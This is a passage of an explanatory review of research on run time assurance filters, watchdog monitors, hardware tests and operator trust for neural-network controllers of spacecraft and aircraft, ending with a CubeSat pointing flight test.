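More recent work supports using RTA with a penalty. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the filter and its penalty made trained controllers worse on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because it removed them together.

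### A few thrust settings or a continuous range

Spacecraft operators usually prefer thrusters that are either fully on or off, but reinforcement learning often produces a continuous range of thrust. A network with continuous output almost never outputs exactly zero thrust, so it keeps using small amounts of fuel. In their 2024 study, Hamilton and colleagues trained 480 agents with either continuous thrust or 3 to 101 fixed settings per axis, at maximum thrusts of 1 newton and 0.1 newtons.

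For inspection, low thrust mattered more than fine control. With continuous thrust, lowering the maximum from 1 newton to 0.1 raised the success rate from 45% to 100%. The best results came with only three thrust settings: 0.1 newtons forward, 0.1 backward, and off. The deputy can coast around the chief for most of the task, with only occasional corrections.

Docking needs frequent small adjustments, and the researchers judged continuous thrust up to 0.1 newtons the best option. It succeeded 84% of the time and used relatively little fuel. Two sets of unevenly spaced thrust settings, with finer steps near zero, both succeeded 100% of the time but used more fuel and switched thrust frequently. A designer who cares more about reliability than fuel could reasonably choose one of these instead.

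### Proving properties of a network directly

The STARS team also worked with researchers at Stanford to see whether they could prove a network safe without relying on RTA. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they proved two properties of a network for two-dimensional docking. The first is a safety property, which is that the deputy never reaches the chief at an unsafe speed. The second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. In this case, the deputy eventually docks from any starting point in a bounded region around the chief.

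The liveness proof is valuable because a safety filter doesn't guarantee that the deputy will dock. A deputy that stayed in a safe orbit forever would satisfy the filter. Such proofs are still limited to small, simple systems. Two-dimensional docking involves two position values and two velocity values. Inspection needs 11 inputs even before the network controls rotation, so the team still relied on RTA for inspection.

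### Drones in place of satellites

All the results so far come from simulation or mathematical proof. To test the software on moving hardware, the team built the Local Intelligent Network of Collaborative Satellites (LINCS) Laboratory, where drones stand in for satellites. A computer calculates how each satellite would move in orbit, scales the path down to fit the room, and makes a drone follow it. Motion-capture cameras track the drone's actual path, and researchers can feed those measurements back to the network and the RTA.

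Dunlap, Hamilton, Hobbs and others reported the inspection tests in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024). They first ran the controller on simulated data and had the drones follow the result. They then closed the loop, so the controller responded to the drones' measured positions. According to the program paper's summary, the deputy stayed on task and within its safety constraints despite disturbances. The summary gives no success rate or number of flights.

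These tests exposed the software to measurement noise, delays and imperfect motion, which the training simulations had mostly left out. They did not include real orbital motion or thrusters, because the computer calculated the orbital dynamics and the drones flew on propellers. *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates* (2024) explored a cheaper version for university laboratories, but only in simulation.

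In a separate hardware test at Georgia Tech, a person used a joystick to control a platform that can tilt and glide like a spacecraft, while the RTA filter kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone. The test involved no neural network, and it supports the claim that the same kind of filter can work with a human as the primary controller.

### Tests on space processors

Processors for spacecraft are often years behind those on the ground because they have to withstand radiation. An optimization filter solves a new problem every cycle, so the team needed to know whether a space processor could run one fast enough. Dunlap and colleagues tested the inspection network and several filters on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant board. They estimated the controller would need to run no more than 10 times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per cycle.

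The table gives the longest time observed for each component running alone, in milliseconds. The filters received random commands, and some tests started from states that might already have been unsafe.

| Component | Radiation-tolerant board | Slowest result on a commercial board |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| Explicit optimization filter | 0.42 | 148 |
| Implicit filter, 10-second prediction steps | 0.81 | 543 |
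| Implicit filter, 1-second prediction steps | 9.2 | 64 |
| Discrete-time filter | 60,000 (stopped) | 579 |

The program paper summarizes these tests more favourably, giving maximum times "well below 2 milliseconds" for the networks and most RTA configurations on both types of processor. In the 2024 measurements, only the network, the explicit filter and one setting of the implicit filter stayed under 2 milliseconds, and only on the radiation-tolerant board. The program paper cites a 2025 conference version of the study, so newer measurements may explain the difference.

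The more important conclusion, that the system can run 10 times a second, is better supported. When the network supplied the commands, the explicit and implicit filters never took more than about 45 milliseconds in the combined tests. The two results over 100 milliseconds for these filters came from random commands and potentially unsafe starting states. The discrete-time filter is the exception because it needs a slower type of solver, and the paper recommends the explicit filter instead.

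The radiation-tolerant board ran C++ and the commercial boards ran Python, so its hardware was not necessarily faster. The researchers had not yet tested radiation-hardened processors, which long missions in high orbits may need.

### Have Leash, a neural-network wingman

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. The RTA, an optimization filter, would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. One of the project's main goals was to conduct the first flight test of such a filter on a full-scale aircraft.

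The planned wingman was either the X-62A VISTA or the Learjet. The aircraft's built-in safety system would disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft left its reduced range of flight conditions, and a safety pilot on board could also take over at any time. To save money, the lead aircraft could be a simulation that sent its position to the real wingman.

The paper uses Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding how accidents could result from design errors, human decisions and interactions between parts, as well as from broken components. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. For example, a turn away from the lead aircraft could be the right command and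 still cause a collision if it came too late. Each dangerous case leads to a safety requirement for the designers.

An earlier flight-test project, Have Raider, used the same method in 2015, but with a conventional controller instead of a neural network. Its automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. In Have Leash, the filter itself would intervene, so the analysis had to cover hazards from the filter's commands as well as the network's.

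## Human supervision, trust and the test in orbit

The STARS team tested its controllers in simulation, on processors and on drones, but not in orbit. In their October 2026 paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which people won't trust a system until it has been tested but won't test it until they trust it. This gap is especially hard to close in space, where few owners will risk a satellite to try out a prototype. Hobbs and colleagues explained in 2022 that no laboratory can fully reproduce the conditions in space, that tests in orbit are expensive, and that a collision could create debris that causes more collisions.

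The 2022 paper describes several ways to build trust gradually. One is to wait until a spacecraft has finished its main mission, when its owners can accept more risk. NASA did this with AEGIS, software that picks scientific targets for a Mars rover. The agency uploaded it to Opportunity in December 2009, after the rover had spent almost six years on Mars. The team let the software plan more and more of an observation before allowing it to carry one out. Another method, taken from drone testing, is to fly two satellites 50 kilometres apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 kilometre apart, so a mistake does not cause a collision.

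### Calibrated trust

Following research on automation, Hobbs and her co-authors define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do in the situation at hand, so more trust is not always better.

Hobbs and Li (2023) write in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. People who trust a system too much use it in situations it was not designed for. US investigators found that such complacency was a major factor when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Too little trust leads people to switch off a system that would have helped them, as pilots might have done with Auto GCAS after a single false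 alarm.

People need the right amount of information to calibrate their trust in a system. Hobbs and Li cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control console did not clearly warn operators of what was happening. They also caution that too many explanations can distract an operator or make a system seem more reliable than it is. Experience also helps, because people learn a system's limits partly by watching it work.

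### The readiness levels

A working group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, turned these ideas into a scale called the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels. NASA's older Technology Readiness Levels rate a technology from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for successful use on a mission. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the older levels are based on the assumption that a trustworthy human is in control, so autonomy needs a separate rating for trust.

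The new scale therefore has two axes, each with nine levels. Autonomy readiness covers how well engineers have tested the system, how realistic the test conditions were, how finished the software is, and how well operators can work with it. Trust readiness depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable: first its designer, then a tester, then an operator, and finally operators in general. High trust in a system with low autonomy readiness can lead to overconfidence, while low trust in one with high autonomy readiness means people are neglecting something useful.

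The paper illustrates both axes with a hypothetical neural network that docks one spacecraft with another:

| Level | Autonomy readiness | Trust readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company chooses reinforcement learning as a possible basis for docking | The design seems reasonable to its designer |
| 2 | A network learns to dock in a very simple simulation | The designer sees the expected performance |
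| 3 | The simulation includes rotation, and engineers compare RTA prototypes | A tester accepts its simulated performance |
| 4 | A detailed simulation includes physical contact, and operators watch demonstrations | A tester accepts it under varied conditions |
| 5 | Moving stand-ins for spacecraft test it on the ground | An operator accepts it in those tests |
| 6 | It runs on the actual flight hardware | An operator accepts it on that hardware |
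| 7 | A real spacecraft practises in orbit with a simulated partner | An operator accepts it for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Two real spacecraft dock, with operators approving each phase | An operator accepts it for many tasks and starting positions |
| 9 | It has succeeded on missions for several programs | Operators accept it universally and ask for it |

The trust axis is useful because it shows when a project has satisfied its engineers but has not yet involved its users. But its criteria are loose. The paper sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" performance, and one sceptical operator could keep a system from level 9 if "universally accepted" is taken literally. The autonomy scale also seems to contain an editing error. Level 6 requires code that meets flight standards, but the software entry for level 7 repeats the level 3 wording about "early prototypes". Hobbs and colleagues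 present the scale as a starting point and ask readers to report how well it works in practice.

### Responsibility for what an AI system does

In *Responsible (use of) AI*, Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) argue that people should aim for the ethical use of AI rather than an "ethical AI". They consider the second phrase dangerous because it suggests that the machine is responsible. Current systems are poor at understanding context, so responsibility should rest with the people and the AI together, from the first design to daily operation. According to the contribution statement, two of the four authors only provided comments, so Lyons and Hobbs probably wrote most of the paper.

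The argument draws on research into how people judge machines. People generally prefer a human to make moral decisions, even when a machine performs better. They also forgive machines' mistakes less readily. In one experiment, an AI teammate had instructions to avoid collateral damage in an air strike but caused a lot of it, and neither an apology nor a denial restored the participants' trust. A machine's stated intentions can also be a problem. For example, a rescue robot might tell a victim that it wants to help and then drive past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route.

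Lyons and colleagues recommend five areas of work:

- Teach ethics and the basics of AI to developers, leaders and users.
- Document what data a model learned from and where it may be unreliable.
- Design systems around the people who use them.
- Use RTA where it can enforce a principle such as safety.
- Train people and AI together in increasingly difficult situations.

Hobbs and Li see limits to RTA. A filter can stop a car from hitting the one in front, but someone still has to decide whether the car may cut off another driver to do so. They say such choices are hard to write as precise rules. They also cite researchers who take the opposite view, that designers can and should program an ethical decision procedure into a learned system.

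Lyons and colleagues briefly apply the idea of RTA to chatbots and image generators. A filter could recognise an unsuitable question and supply a prepared answer, or alter a request for a picture of the "ideal fighter pilot" so that the images don't show only white men. These examples apply the idea much more loosely than a spacecraft filter does, because nobody has defined a safe set for a conversation or proved that the system stays inside it. Lyons and colleagues also say that their recommendations may have limited application beyond military AI.

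The paper discusses a critique of AI ethics by the researcher Munn. The paper says that designers, testers and the leaders of organisations that sell or use AI need to be accountable, and that external regulators may have to enforce this. It doesn't explain how to divide the blame when an operator, a commander and a developer have all contributed to a failure, which is the hardest part of assigning responsibility to a "human-AI system".

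Hobbs has also worked on research policy. The October 2026 paper lists her as first author of AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper on autonomy on board air and space vehicles. However, AIAA credits the white paper to a task force and its board approved it, so it represents a collective position. Hobbs made a related point under her own name in Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024): "We need a strategy to fully harness these technologies." She warned that without one, other countries could move ahead.

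### The STARS operator interface

Hobbs and Li distinguish three ways to divide control between a person and an autonomous system. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and guides it. With a human out of the loop, the system works independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. Requiring approval for every action suits slow decisions, such as planning a path, but a person may not be able to approve thruster commands fast enough.

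STARS put the human "on the loop", in a supervisory role. According to the program paper by Hobbs and colleagues, the team developed a prototype interface through repeated discussions with Space Force personnel. The operator states a preference, such as saving time or fuel, and sees several predicted paths, each from a different algorithm trained for different priorities and starting conditions. The operator then chooses one or substitutes a manual plan.

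The operator also controls the RTA settings. Each constraint appears as a tile, with a help card that explains it using a diagram. The operator can rank constraints by dragging their tiles, change a limit, or turn a constraint on or off. A planned timeline would show when the RTA filter intervened and why, for example to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. If the autonomy performs badly, the operator can override it with scripted commands.

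The team originally wanted operators to be able to change the network's goals during a mission, for instance to give more weight to saving fuel. A network trained in a STARS study could do this and used much less fuel than the baseline networks, but the method was not mature enough for the interface. Operators could choose a different network but had little control over its individual actions, so most of their direct control came through the RTA.

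This choice reflects a view about how to align a system with human goals. The program paper discusses an experiment by other researchers in which people played a cooperative game with AI partners. Partners that recognised the person's role and adapted to it did better than those that kept one role or changed roles at random. The STARS team also wanted the system to match human goals, but had the operator direct it explicitly so that it did not have to infer what the operator wanted. An explicit instruction is easier to inspect than a guess the system has learned to make, but it gives the operator more to do, and the system cannot detect by itself that the operator's priorities have changed.

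The filter enforces only the rules that the operator leaves on, at the limits the operator sets, so a mistake in the settings could remove a protection that engineers had carefully verified. When the program paper appeared in January 2025, the team had connected the interface to the drone laboratory and shown that changes took effect in real time. It had not yet measured how the interface affected operators, including whether it helped them avoid such mistakes, but planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators.

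### From simulation to a CubeSat

The October 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues at The Aerospace Corporation sets out a sequence of tests for closing the trust gap. Engineers start with simple simulations and move on to detailed ones. They then run the software on the flight processor, add real control hardware, and, if necessary, use robots or drones to imitate the spacecraft's motion, before finally testing in orbit.

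At every stage the controller works in a closed loop, responding to the results of its own commands. Traditional spacecraft tests often feed the software recorded data instead, which can show that the code runs on time but not where a series of its decisions would take the spacecraft.

The team tried the sequence on a neural network that chooses where a satellite should point. Hobbs had developed the network from the STARS research with researchers at Texas A&M and elsewhere. Pointing is a sensible place to start because it involves only rotation. A bad command could turn the solar panels or antenna the wrong way, but that is less dangerous than a bad thruster command near another spacecraft. The University of Würzburg had already demonstrated in orbit a neural network that controlled a satellite's orientation by directly commanding its reaction wheels and magnetic actuators. The Aerospace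 Corporation's network worked at a higher level, choosing a series of orientations for the satellite's ordinary control system to follow.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, including searches for conditions that would make the network fail. It then ran ten tests on the flight processor and eight with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The team skipped the robotic stage because the controller did not use cameras or other sensors that needed a physical scene.

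The flight used a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. As the Sun moved towards the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. It met the Sun requirement throughout the test but stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

Missing the target was not necessarily a mistake. If the Sun is θ degrees from the target, a sensor that stays within 30 degrees of the target can be at most θ + 30 degrees from the Sun. Both requirements can therefore be met only if

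θ + 30 ≥ 45, or θ ≥ 15

The paper does not state the angle between the Sun and the target at 1,250 seconds. If it was less than 15 degrees, any controller would have had to break one of the rules, and protecting the sensor was the right choice. If it was larger, the network may have given up more of the mission than it needed to.

The ground tests matched the flight closely. The satellite's orientation usually differed by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns. However, the team reran the simulations after the flight using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. The match is good evidence that the models represent this satellite well, but the simulations did not forecast the flight, so Hobbs and colleagues' conclusion that "ground-based testing can accurately predict on-orbit behavior" is too strong. They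 also say that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the likely range of performance.

The evidence is also narrow because the paper analyses only one scenario in orbit. The hardware tests did not include deliberate faults, such as a broken sensor or a weak reaction wheel. The framework recommends testing with human operators, but the case study does not report any. On the 2022 scale, the network might be at about level 7 for autonomy, but its trust level is unknown.

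### The watchdog and the safety filter

The team also tested BetterNet, a "watchdog" that predicts how well a neural network will perform. Engineers run the network through many simulations, record the activity inside its layers and whether it meets its requirements, and fit a statistical model that links the two. During a mission, the model uses the network's internal activity to estimate the probability that the network will meet its requirements. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike those in the simulations.

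The team trained BetterNet on simulations and evaluated it on the flight data. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. The outlier score stayed low, indicating that the situation resembled those in the simulations.

A spacecraft can satisfy every rule that an RTA filter enforces and still fail its mission. A watchdog can warn of that failure, but it cannot prevent it or prove that the spacecraft is safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that when the watchdog's prediction is low, the system switches to a simpler controller that can continue the mission. This would be less disruptive than the usual "safe mode", in which a spacecraft stops work, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions.

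The BetterNet result is promising, but the test was fairly easy. The Sun's path is predictable, so engineers could also have predicted the conflict between the two requirements with an ordinary calculation. A harder test would be a failure that engineers had not foreseen. One event is not enough to show how often the watchdog gives false alarms, and the low outlier score means the flight did not test whether the watchdog can detect an unfamiliar situation.

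The flight provides even less evidence about RTA, because Hobbs and colleagues left the analysis of the filter's performance to a later paper. They credit the network with avoiding the Sun and do not report whether the filter had to intervene. The network's place in the control system also limits the choice of filter, because a filter that can change only pointing directions cannot directly limit the torque or speed of a turn. According to the paper, engineers must then use a switching design or a command reference governor, which changes the instructions a controller receives instead of the commands it sends. Both tend to intervene more often than necessary.

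Safety would depend more heavily on watchdogs and RTA if satellites learned in orbit, because engineers would have less opportunity to test each new version of a network before it took control. Hobbs and colleagues expect networks to train only on the ground at first, and later to receive regular updates from the ground. Their framework covers these two stages, and they say that learning in orbit will need additional methods of verification.
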